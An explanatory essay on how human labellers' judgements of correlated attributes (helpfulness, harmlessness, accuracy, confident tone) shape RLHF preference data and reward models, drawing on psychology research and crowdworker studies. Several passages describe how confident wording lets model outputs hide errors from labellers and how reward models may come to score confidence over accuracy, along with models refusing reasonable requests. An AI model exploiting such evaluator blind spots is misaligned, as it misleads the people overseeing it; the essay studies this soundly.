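# How human labellers' judgement of correlated attributes affects preference data for reward modelling

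## Preference labels, reward models and three kinds of correlation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. A language model writes two responses to the same request, and a person, called a labeller, picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Labellers may be contractors, crowdworkers or users of a chat product. Their judgement matters most for tasks with no right answer, such as choosing the kinder of two condolence letters, because a program cannot check the result as it could check a sum. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert explains that developers turn to preferences for such tasks.

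A response has many attributes that a labeller may care about, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy, brevity and politeness. These seldom vary independently. For example, accurate answers are often helpful, and thorough answers are rarely brief. Labellers who cannot check every attribute tend to infer one from another. The reward model is fitted only to their choices, which may not show whether they valued an attribute or mistakenly inferred another from it. If labellers want accuracy and treat a confident tone as a sign of it, the resulting reward model may score responses on confidence.

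### From a choice to a score

The basic task in preference labelling is to compare two responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes an interface in which the labeller chats with a model, sees two candidate responses at each turn, and chooses one to continue with. For ordinary requests, labellers were asked to choose the more helpful and honest response. In a second task, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues mostly let the labellers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

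In many interfaces, labellers also rate how much better the winner is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two common designs, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Most of this detail disappears before training. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons where the labeller had reported the weakest preference and treated all the remaining preferences as equally strong.

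To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength and set the chance that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

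The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so equal rewards give 0.5. If A has a reward of 1.5 and B has a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a labeller chooses A is 0.73.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a request and response together. Training adjusts it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as making this loss small, on average, over the dataset:

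loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

In the example above, a labeller who chooses A produces a loss of 0.31 and a labeller who chooses B a loss of 1.31. Suppose 100 labellers compare this pair and 73 choose A. The average loss would be 0.69 with a reward difference of 0, 0.58 with a difference of 1, and 0.67 with a difference of 2. The loss at 1 is close to the minimum, so the fitted difference reproduces the labellers' split. In practice a pair often has just one label, so the model also has to learn from similar pairs.

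The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a request doesn't change the predicted choices. This means that a score of 3 on one request can't be compared with a score of 1 on another. The formula also assumes that a single number can order the responses, which is impossible when preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert points out in his lecture that real preferences depend on context and framing, drift over time, and can even be circular in this way.

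### Attribute weights and trade-off rates

A reward model outputs one number, and nothing inside it need correspond to "helpfulness". It is still useful to describe that number as if it were a sum over attributes:

r = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × harmlessness

Each attribute weight w is the amount the reward changes when that attribute goes up by one unit and the other stays fixed. The trade-off rate is the ratio of the two weights. With w₁ = 0.5 for helpfulness and w₂ = 1 for harmlessness, a response that loses two units of helpfulness and gains one of harmlessness keeps the same score. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a reward of this form with a weight of ¼ on truthfulness and ¾ on following instructions, both on a scale from 0 to 5. Under this reward, one extra point for following instructions offsets a loss of three points of truthfulness.

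The ratio of the two weights determines how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of the other. If both weights double, the reward differences double and the predicted choices become more clear-cut, as though the labellers had become more consistent, but the ratio stays the same. If only one weight doubles, the reward model will favour different responses, and so will the AI system that developers train against it.

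A developer can also set the weights by hand. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains one reward model for irrelevant or repetitive text, another for factual errors and a third for missing information, then takes a weighted sum of their outputs. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, and raises the weight on cost during training whenever the average cost exceeds a limit. Both designs make the trade-off rate explicit. With the usual single reward model, nobody chooses the rate, which results from the labellers' choices, including any mistakes they made.

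### Three meanings of "correlation"

One user asks how to descale a kettle, and another, in an example from Dai and colleagues, asks how to become a serial killer. Helpfulness and harmlessness are "correlated" for both requests, but the word can mean three different things.

It can mean correlation in the responses, where the attributes actually vary together from one response to another. A competent reply about the kettle gives the right amount of vinegar and reminds the user to rinse, while a careless one gets the amount wrong and suggests adding bleach, which reacts with vinegar to release chlorine gas. Across many such replies, the more helpful ones are also safer. For the second request the correlation is negative, since a fuller answer is more dangerous and a refusal is safe but useless. Bai and colleagues were describing this pattern when they wrote that the two qualities "often stand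 in opposition". Correlation in this sense depends on the collection of responses, so a different mix of requests, or a different model writing the replies, will change it. A developer who pools kettle questions with murder questions may even find a correlation near zero and wrongly conclude that the attributes are unrelated.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give examples unrelated to danger. Work-related requests tend to get formal replies, and complete answers are seldom succinct. If two attributes always varied together, we could not tell from any number of labels which one the labellers cared about.

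Perceived correlation is how strongly a labeller believes that two attributes go together, or treats them as if they did, whether or not they do. The lens model, a standard model in psychology that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) summarise in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, explains why such beliefs matter. A judge cannot observe qualities such as informativeness directly and has to infer them from cues, the visible features of the response. For example, a labeller who knows no chemistry might read a kettle reply with neat numbered steps and an assured tone, decide that it is helpful, and assume that it is also safe. That assumption is wrong if the steps include the bleach. On the dangerous request, a labeller may hold the opposite belief, that any reply which engages with the question is harmful. That rule works for most replies, but it fails for the kind that Bai and colleagues nickname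 the "hostage negotiator", which explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. Such a reply is both safe and useful, but a labeller following the rule would prefer a bare "I can't answer that."

When a labeller cannot check one attribute directly, inferring it from another is the best guess available, provided the labeller's belief about how the two are related holds for the responses being judged. But a judgement of harmlessness inferred from helpfulness is partly a second judgement of helpfulness. Labellers may also link their ratings of different attributes without any such belief, as when a good overall impression raises the rating of every attribute (the halo effect).

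Finally, "correlation" can mean that the value of one attribute depends on the level of another. Statisticians call this an interaction. It concerns what people want, and it would remain even if the attributes were unrelated in the responses and the labeller judged each of them perfectly. More help with the kettle is a good thing. More help with becoming a serial killer makes a bad response worse. A weighted sum with fixed weights cannot express this. Let harmlessness be +1 or −1 and let helpfulness, in the narrow sense of how fully the reply does what the user asked, run from 0 to 5. With the weights from before, 0.5 and 1, a refusal scores 1, a sketchy set of instructions for murder scores −0.5, and a complete set scores 1.5. The complete instructions win. Now replace the sum with

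r = harmlessness × (1 + helpfulness)

The refusal still scores 1, but the sketchy instructions score −2 and the complete ones −6. A fully helpful and safe reply about the kettle scores 6. This scoring better matches the model Bai and colleagues say they wanted, one that helps when help is appropriate and politely declines when it is not.

How much the attributes interact depends on how they are defined. On a finer harmlessness scale, the complete instructions would score well below the sketchy ones, and a plain weighted sum might then rank all three replies correctly. Labellers may also define "helpful" more broadly, so that assisting a murder doesn't count as helpful, and this definition would already resolve much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The weight on an attribute can also depend on the type of request. In another of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples,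 the ideal conciseness is higher for a summary than for creative writing, so shortening the text improves a summary but may make a creative piece worse.

All three kinds of correlation can produce the same pattern of choices in a dataset. Suppose that labellers keep rejecting detailed replies to alarming requests. The detailed replies may have been the harmful ones. The labellers may have assumed so without reading closely. Or they may have read closely, found some harm, and decided that the detail made it worse. A developer who has only the choices cannot tell these cases apart, yet each needs a different response. The first needs more varied pairs, and the second needs a better question or a better-informed labeller. The third needs a reward model that can represent how the effect of detail depends on harm.

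### What an overall label hides

An overall label is a single choice of the better response, all things considered. Wu and colleagues object that such labels do not indicate which aspects of a text influenced the labeller, and the arithmetic supports their objection. The table shows four pairs and two imaginary labellers who judge both attributes correctly. The first labeller gives helpfulness a weight of 0.5 and harmlessness a weight of 1, and the second reverses these weights.

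| Pair | Helpfulness, A minus B | Harmlessness, A minus B | First labeller's chance of choosing A | Second labeller's chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is more helpful, equally safe | +2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| A is safer, equally helpful | 0 | +1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| A is better on both | +1 | +0.5 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| A is safer, B is more helpful | −2 | +2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

For the first labeller, the reward difference is 1 on all four pairs, so the label "A" is the same whether it came from helpfulness, from harmlessness, or from one outweighing the other. The two labellers have opposite priorities, but both will probably choose A on the first three pairs and tend to disagree only on the last.

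That last pair is a conflict pair, in which one response is better on one attribute and the other is better on another. For the serial-killer request, Dai and colleagues describe a response A that refuses and mentions the legal risks, and a response B that is more complete and better structured. B is better on helpfulness and A on harmlessness. Leaving noise aside, a labeller who chooses the safer response in the last row of the table shows that they value a unit of harmlessness more than a unit of helpfulness. No choice in the other three rows could show that, since any labeller who likes both attributes would lean towards A.

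Dai and colleagues think that a single question about a pair of responses confuses labellers when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, because they have to decide for themselves how to resolve the conflict. They instead ask labellers to judge the same two responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues used different conversations for each attribute, so no pair received both judgements. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that in this kind of design the labeller's goal correlates with the type of request, so the data contain little about how someone looking for helpfulness would judge the replies to a dangerous prompt.

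A rule that discards weak preferences could also remove a larger share of conflict pairs than of other pairs, because the two replies' advantages partly cancel and many of the choices may feel close. Perceived correlation causes a different problem, because the labeller may not notice the conflict. For example, a labeller might compare the neat kettle reply that includes bleach with a vaguer reply that is safe. If they think the neat reply is safe too, they see no trade-off and choose it. The developer, who knows about the bleach, may then read the choice as evidence that labellers will give up safety for clear instructions.

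## How people judge attributes that go together

A labeller who takes neat formatting as a sign of safety believes the two attributes go together. The belief may come from replies the labeller has read, or from a general sense that careful writers are careful about everything. Psychologists studied both sources long before reward models existed, in experiments with number pairs, ink blots and videotaped teachers. This research shows how people tend to judge several qualities of one thing, but hardly any of it involved AI responses, so it applies to labellers only by analogy.

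### Estimating a correlation from examples

The usual measure of correlation, r, is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a straight line. Jennings, Amabile and Ross (1982), in *Informal covariation assessment*, tested how well laypeople detect such relationships. In one task, people briefly studied ten pairs of numbers, decided whether the relationship was positive or negative, and marked its strength on a 100-point scale. The numbers didn't represent anything, so prior beliefs could not affect the judgements. The average mark for a correlation of 0.4 was in the bottom 10 to 15 points of the scale, according to Well, Boyce and colleagues (1988), in *Prediction and judgment as indicators of sensitivity to covariation of continuous variables*. The average reached the middle of the scale only when the correlation was near 0.85.

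A low rating is not necessarily an error. With a correlation of 0.4, a straight-line prediction from one quantity accounts for 16% of the variation in the other (0.4 squared), and someone who gives a rating of 15 may be sensibly reporting that share. Because ratings are ambiguous in this way, Well and colleagues collected predictions as well. They gave 40 undergraduates figures on commuting distance and work efficiency for 60 employees at each of three companies. Half the students only looked at the figures before rating the relationship. The other half also predicted the efficiency of the last 30 employees in each set and saw the right answer after every guess.

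| True correlation | Average rating (0–100), students who only looked | Average rating (0–100), students who also predicted | Change in predicted efficiency per unit of distance | Ideal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 29 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 33 | 42 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 57 | 61 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

The students who only looked hardly distinguished a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.1, and both groups rated an almost absent relationship at about 30 out of 100. The predictions were much better, with slopes close to the ideal. People can evidently learn a relationship and use it without being able to state its strength, so a developer who asks labellers how closely tone and accuracy go together may learn little about how much those labellers rely on tone. Unlike the students who made predictions, labellers rarely find out whether a confident answer was right, so they have few chances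 to correct a mistaken belief.

### Seeing a correlation that is absent

Jennings and colleagues found that people underestimate correlations in meaningless data but tend to overestimate correlations that their existing theories lead them to expect.

The classic demonstration that people see links between unrelated attributes used the Draw-a-Person test, in which a clinician infers personality traits from a patient's drawings. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *Illusory Correlation*, describe how Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinical psychologists in 1967 which features of a drawing went with which traits. Of these psychologists, 91% linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness, and 82% linked a large or emphasised head to intelligence. Earlier studies had found no such links. The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each paired at random with two statements about the person who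 drew it, for example that he was suspicious of other people. No feature went with any trait, but the students reported the same links as the clinicians. In 1969 the Chapmans got the same result with ink blots and supposed signs of homosexuality, which psychiatrists then classed as a disorder.

Loren Chapman used the term "illusory correlation" for cases where people report a correlation that doesn't exist, overstate one that does, or get its direction wrong. A labeller who assumes that fuller answers are safer would get the direction wrong on a batch of dangerous requests, where fuller answers are less safe.

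A connection in meaning may be enough to produce an illusory correlation. In another of Chapman's experiments, summarised in OpenJDM's *Illusory correlations*, students saw various word pairs equally often but reported seeing "lion-tiger" more often than "hat-tiger". Lang, Raulin and Chapman (1978), in *Illusory correlation and associative strength of words*, found a similar illusion among 155 undergraduates for words and the colours people associate with them. However, an earlier study by Hartsough had found less illusion where the association was stronger. A labeller might still link "polite" and "harmless" just because they are close in meaning.

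Selective memory can add to the effect. Watts and colleagues explain that people attend mostly to cases where both things are present. Suppose a labeller reads 100 replies, of which 60 are confident and accurate, 20 confident and wrong, 15 hesitant and accurate, and 5 hesitant and wrong. Three quarters of the confident replies are accurate, and so are three quarters of the hesitant ones, so confidence does not predict accuracy here. But the 60 confident, accurate replies are easy to remember, and they seem to confirm that confidence is a sign of accuracy.

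People can link two attributes they have never observed together. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) showed people descriptions of behaviour by members of a large and a small group. Participants associated the more common kind of behaviour, good or bad, with the large group, even when the experimenters never revealed which group each person belonged to. The association was stronger in people with less working memory and in people whose memory was loaded with a second task. By analogy, a labeller who knows that most replies are long and that most are accurate might conclude that the long replies are the accurate ones, especially when tired or rushed.

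Training does little to stop people seeing links that are not there. Watts and colleagues report a study in which Dowling and Graham paired the scale names of a widely used personality questionnaire with statements about behaviour, so that no statement went with one scale more than another. Undergraduates saw a link for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw one for nine. Fear can also distort these judgements. Tomarken, Mineka and Cook showed women slides of snakes or spiders, flowers and mushrooms, each followed equally often by a shock, a tone or nothing. Women with a strong fear of the animals overestimated how often a shock had followed slides of those animals. A labeller who finds a topic frightening might overestimate how often replies about it are harmful, though the experiment did not test judgements of text.

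### The halo effect

A general impression can also influence how raters judge every attribute they are asked about, an error Edward Thorndike named the halo effect. In a 1915 study of employees at two large companies, he noticed that supervisors' estimates of intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were all highly correlated, and to a similar degree. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, found the same pattern in military ratings. Officers' ratings of physique correlated 0.31 with their ratings of intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. For aviators, ratings of ability as an officer and skill as a flyer correlated 0.67 on average, where Thorndike expected 0.25 at most.

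The similarity of the correlations is suspicious, because real qualities should be related to different degrees. Intelligence, for example, should correlate more strongly with technical skill than with physique. The size of the correlations is weaker evidence, because interpreting it depends on Thorndike's own estimate of what the true figure could be.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that correlated ratings alone cannot prove a halo effect. Pleasant people may be better-looking on average. Raters may also have standards that produce a correlation without one judgement influencing another. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a football player who likes hearty men and admires brawn, and a drama student who likes witty men and admires a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, both raters will give correlated scores for likability and looks, although they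 favour different people. Two labellers' scores for helpfulness and clarity could be correlated in the same way if one prefers chatty replies in everyday words and the other prefers terse replies in technical terms.

To show that an overall impression influences how people judge an attribute, an experimenter has to change the impression while keeping the attribute the same. Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who spoke English with a strong accent. He was warm and respectful of his students in one, and cold and distrustful in the other. Each of 118 students watched one version, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Average liking on an eight-point scale was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his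 appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. His accent appealed to about half of those who saw the warm version and very few of those who saw the cold one.

The instructor may have smiled more when playing the warm teacher, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. The silent films could not rule out a difference in his accent between the performances. The questions also asked students how they thought they would feel about each characteristic if they took his course, and finding a man's mannerisms more irritating after he has been unpleasant is not obviously a mistake. A similar change in a rating of factual accuracy would be harder to defend.

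Asking raters about the influence did not reveal it. When Nisbett and Wilson asked students whether their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings, most said no. In a separate group, those who had seen the cold teacher reported the opposite influence, saying that his looks, manner and accent had made them like him less. Labellers who sincerely say that they judged accuracy separately from tone may be mistaken in the same way.

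An experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson discuss, is closer to labelling because people judged a text. Male students rated an essay more highly when they believed that an attractive woman had written it, and the difference was largest when the essay was poor. They had the whole essay, so they were not filling in missing information. However, the essay's supposed author is not an attribute of its text, so this effect is related to the halo effect between attributes but is not a clear example of it.

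One attribute can also affect some ratings but not others. Kelley (1950) describes earlier findings that changing "warm" to "cold" in a description altered the impression of certain other qualities, but did not make all of them better or worse. Changing "polite" to "blunt" had less effect. Developers therefore cannot detect every influence of one attribute on another by asking about an overall impression.

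Research on workplace ratings has gone furthest in trying to separate the real correlation between qualities from the correlation that raters add. In his review *Ubiquitous Halo* (1981), Cooper called the first "true halo" and the second "illusory halo". He traced illusory halo to causes such as seeing too little of a person's behaviour and having vaguely defined categories to rate. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* tested whether ratings are more correlated when the real qualities are, using sets of videotapes in which the real correlation varied widely. The real correlation had only a small effect on the correlation in the ratings, and only extreme differences showed up reliably. This suggests that labellers' ratings are a poor guide to how correlated the attributes of the responses really are.

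The two parts are so hard to separate that *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a later review, proposed a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research. It also questioned whether halo is always a rater's error and always harmful. A high correlation between labellers' ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness therefore does not show bias by itself. Distinguishing bias from a real correlation requires further evidence about the responses.

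### How the lens model works

Two judgements can also become correlated because a person bases both on the same cues. The lens model can be used to calculate how much correlation this produces. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it to explain perception, and Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgement in 1955. Chen and colleagues use it for ratings of AI responses.

Suppose a labeller has to judge whether replies are accurate without looking anything up. The hidden quality is accuracy, and the two visible cues are whether a reply names its sources and how confident it sounds. Accuracy correlates 0.6 with named sources and 0.1 with a confident tone, and the cues are unrelated to each other. The labeller relies mostly on tone, so the judgements correlate 0.3 with sources and 0.6 with tone. These correlations are the labeller's weights on the cues.

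Three things then determine how closely the judgements match the truth:

correlation of judgement with truth = R₁ × R₂ × G

- R₁ is how well the cues would predict accuracy if someone combined them in the best way. Here it is √(0.6² + 0.1²), or 0.61.
- R₂ is how consistently the labeller follows their own weighting of the cues, here √(0.3² + 0.6²), or 0.67.
- G is how well the labeller's weighting matches the best one. It equals (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6) / (0.61 × 0.67), or 0.59.

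The product is 0.24. This assumes that the full equation's other term, for anything the labeller picks up beyond a weighted sum of the cues, is zero. A perfectly consistent labeller with the same mistaken weights would reach 0.36. A labeller with ideal weights and the original inconsistency would reach 0.41. Nobody could exceed 0.61 without better cues, such as a chance to check the sources.

If the same labeller also judges harmlessness, with a weight of 0.1 on sources and 0.6 on tone, the two sets of judgements will correlate at 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.39, even if accuracy and harmlessness are unrelated in the replies. The correlation arises mostly because the labeller relies on confident tone in both judgements, and it doesn't require a general impression of the reply.

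Researchers estimate how much weight a judge gives each cue from repeated judgements of items whose cues vary. Chen and colleagues note that these estimates only partly match the weights people report. The mismatch may arise because the judge lacks insight or is inconsistent, or because the researcher measured different cues from those the judge had in mind. Even so, Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, combined results for 249 tasks from 86 articles and found that judgements were fairly accurate on average. The most effective feedback told people about the task, for example how the cues relate to the hidden quality being judged.

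### Perceived risk and benefit

Judgements of a technology's risks and benefits are a close parallel to judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. In *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) examined how people rate the risks and benefits of activities and technologies. The more benefit people saw in something, the less risk they tended to see in it. This pattern was linked to how favourably they viewed the activity or technology overall. Slovic has argued that actual risks and benefits are probably positively correlated, because societies seldom tolerate an activity that is dangerous and of little use.

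Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson (2000) ran two experiments on the cause of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit, reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In the first, time pressure made the relationship stronger. In the second, people read information about only the risks or only the benefits of an item, which tended to change their judgement of the other too. For example, reading that the benefits of nuclear power were high tended to lower its perceived risk. They propose that people consult a quick good or bad feeling about the item and derive both judgements from it.

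If the finding applies to labelling, labellers will probably judge a reply that makes a good impression to be both more helpful and more harmless than it is. Helpfulness and harmlessness do go together in answers to the question about descaling a kettle, so the error will often go unnoticed there. When a request is dangerous, more helpful replies tend to be more harmful, but labellers might still think a well-organised set of instructions is less dangerous than a clumsy one.

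I would not rely heavily on this analogy. People in these studies judged whole technologies, which they knew mostly by reputation, whereas a labeller can read the reply. They also rated items one at a time. A labeller compares two replies to the same request, so a bad feeling about the topic applies to both and may cancel out. The analogy is most plausible when the labeller cannot check the harm, as with a chemical recipe, and least plausible when the harm is visible, as with an insult.

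### When the inference is reasonable

It is often reasonable for people to guess an unseen attribute from a correlated one, as a statistician would. Psychologists who report an illusory correlation have usually set the true correlation to zero, though nothing in their participants' ordinary experience gave them reason to expect that.

We can say when the guess pays off. Measure helpfulness and harmlessness in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be the true correlation between them in the replies. A labeller who cannot see harmlessness guesses that it equals b times helpfulness, where b is the perceived correlation. The average squared error of this guess is

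1 − 2br + b²

A labeller who ignores helpfulness and always guesses the average has an error of 1. A labeller who instead infers from helpfulness, believing the correlation is 0.6, has an error of 0.64 if that belief is correct, 1 if the true correlation is 0.3, 1.36 if it is 0, and 1.72 if it is −0.3. In general, when the labeller believes the correlation is positive, inferring beats guessing the average as long as the true correlation is more than half as strong as the labeller believes.

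The consequences of different mistakes also matter. Watts and colleagues describe an evolutionary argument that seeing too many patterns can be safer than seeing too few, since mistaking a branch for a snake is less dangerous than mistaking a snake for a branch. A labeller who treats every detailed reply to an alarming question as harmful could offer the same defence, but their labels would then reflect how bad they think a missed harm would be, as well as how likely the harm is.

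But this defence covers only attributes that people cannot see, and Nisbett and Wilson's students could see the instructor. It also fails if a labeller applies a correlation learned from recipes and travel tips to a batch of risky questions.

A labeller who guesses harmlessness from helpfulness adds no information about harmlessness, even if the guesses are as accurate as the available information allows. If the labeller always sets harmlessness at 0.6 times helpfulness, the two judgements correlate perfectly, although the attributes correlate at only 0.6. The remaining errors are concentrated in the replies where the attributes diverge, which are often the ones a developer needs to learn the trade-off rate.

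### Choosing when attributes conflict

When people do notice a conflict between attributes, they seem to work harder. In *Correlation, Conflict, and Choice*, Bettman, Johnson, Luce and Coupey (1993) recorded which information people looked at before choosing among options. When attributes were negatively correlated, so that an option good on one was usually poor on another, people looked at more of the information, spread their attention more evenly, and did more to evaluate each option as a whole. They were more selective when attributes were positively correlated.

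Judging replies on one attribute is a sensible way to save effort when the attributes usually agree. Suppose a labeller values two attributes equally but looks at only one. If the differences between replies follow a bell curve and the attributes correlate at 0.6, then in 85% of pairs the labeller will still pick the reply they would have chosen after weighing both. The figure is 75% when the attributes are unrelated and 65% when the correlation is −0.6. A labeller who mostly sees pairs in which the attributes agree therefore has little reason to give up the shortcut. Bettman and colleagues' participants could look up the value of each attribute directly, so they were less likely to miss a conflict than a labeller who infers one attribute from the other.

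Even when people see both attributes clearly, how they trade them off depends on the question they are asked. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, described two road-safety programmes to different groups of people. One would reduce annual deaths to 500 and cost $55 million. The other would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. The first would therefore save 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. When people had to choose, 67% took the first programme. Others saw the same programmes with the cost of the first one missing, and had to fill in the amount that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of them gave an answer implying that they would prefer the first programme at $55 million.

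People give the attribute they regard as more important more weight when they choose between options than when they match one option to another. Tversky and colleagues call this the prominence effect. They explain it by saying that a choice lets people fall back on a simple reason, such as "lives matter more than money", while matching makes them think in amounts.

Labellers usually give preferences by choosing between replies. If they regard avoiding harm as more important than helpfulness, their choices may give it more weight than their answers would if they were asked how much more helpful a slightly riskier reply would have to be to be equally good. This difference doesn't come from misjudging either attribute, so better information about the replies would not remove it. The developer has to decide which weighting the reward model should learn.

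## What labellers do when they rate AI responses

Two studies examine whether people who rate AI responses infer one attribute from another. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran experiments with crowdworkers. Chen and colleagues (October 2026) analysed ratings from late 2023. Both studies are mostly about accuracy, tone and length, and neither measured what labellers believe about helpfulness and harmlessness.

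### One fault affects other ratings

In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check 900 responses for ten kinds of error, including false statements, self-contradiction, repetition, going off topic and refusing a reasonable request. The responses answered requests to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. Four language models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. A separate group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important.

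The researchers hid a test in some of the pairs by using the model's answer to a different request as one of the two responses. For example, an article about a bank merger might appear with one summary of the merger and one of a football match. The football summary is off topic and misrepresents the article, but being under the wrong article doesn't make its facts less true or make it contradict itself more. The crowdworkers still marked these misplaced responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the responses beside them. They did not mark the misplaced responses down for repetition, refusal or formatting.

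The workers made this mistake even though the instructions told them to judge each kind of error separately, and explained that a correct but irrelevant response should fail on relevance and pass on factuality and contradiction. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because they gave the misplaced response the lower rating more than 97% of the time. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an opinion of a response and then find errors to match it, which would be a halo effect.

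The crowdworkers may also have misunderstood the questions. Someone who treats the article as the source of truth will think a summary full of football scores is false. "Contradicts itself" is easy to misread as "contradicts the request". The ratings that did not change fit both explanations, because refusals and repeated phrases are obvious at a glance, while checking facts takes work. In either case, the developer gets a factuality label that partly measures relevance. The test doesn't show how large this effect is in ordinary labelling, where two responses to the same request rarely differ so obviously.

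Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most, and false statements lowered it much less. The small effect of false statements could mean that people don't care much about accuracy, or it could arise because the estimate relied on the crowdworkers' own error marks. If they overlooked most false statements, many of the responses they marked as accurate were inaccurate too, and comparing these with the responses they marked as inaccurate would understate how much people mind an error they notice.

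### Confident tone and missed errors

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They used four style instructions with five models: to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, to use simple language, and to use complex language. Some responses had no style instruction. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 responses for errors without seeing the instructions. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves.

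| Style | False statements found by crowdworkers | False statements found by researchers | Request misrepresented, according to crowdworkers | Request misrepresented, according to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the tone became more confident, the crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and the researchers found more. The researchers may have found the fewest errors in the cautious responses because these tended to be short and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Given these figures, a labeller trying to choose the more accurate of a cautious response and an assertive one would tend to choose the wrong one.

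The crowdworkers had little time to check for errors. The instructions asked them to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes checking both responses for every kind of error. They probably had to rely on cues, and in this sample an assertive tone seems to have been, at best, uninformative about accuracy.

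The researchers' figures are less certain than the crowdworkers'. If the researchers spread their 300 checks evenly over the five styles, each of their percentages is based on about 60 responses, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three responses. They also knew what they expected to find, and they admit that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. We can be more confident that crowdworkers missed many errors in every style, and the largest share in the assertive responses.

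The instructions changed the content of the responses as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction said it knew little about the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin. Refusals rose from 3.5% of responses to 24%, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison, though they report that including them does not significantly change the conclusions. Because the content differed, the errors in the assertive responses may simply have been harder to spot.

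*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a cleaner test. The researchers took an AI system's written reasoning, with and without inserted errors, and edited the same text to sound more or less confident. Confident wording lowered the odds that people detected an error by about 40%, so if half the readers would have caught an error in neutral wording, about 38% would catch it in confident wording. The effect was strongest for omissions. People's agreement with the conclusion and their reported trust did not change, so asking labellers how much they trusted a response would not have revealed the problem.

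Complex language influenced labellers less than an assertive tone did, so they evidently do not take every sign of expertise as a sign of accuracy. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment found false statements in 5.1% of the simply worded responses and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6% respectively.

Responses that one group of crowdworkers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher quality ratings from another group, with a correlation of 0.68. Because different people gave the two ratings, the correlation cannot come from people making their own scores consistent. But assertive responses may really have been better, or good responses may have seemed more assertive. The assertiveness question also measured tone poorly, because crowdworkers were asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and a good answer is usually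 more persuasive than a bad one.

Because the experiment varied the style instruction, it provides some evidence about whether style affects scores. Labellers gave slightly higher quality scores to responses written with the assertive instruction than to those with no style instruction, and gave the lowest scores to the cautious ones. Some cautious responses deserved low scores, as the gin example shows, so the experiment is stronger evidence that confident wording makes errors harder to notice than that people prefer confidence when the content is equally good.

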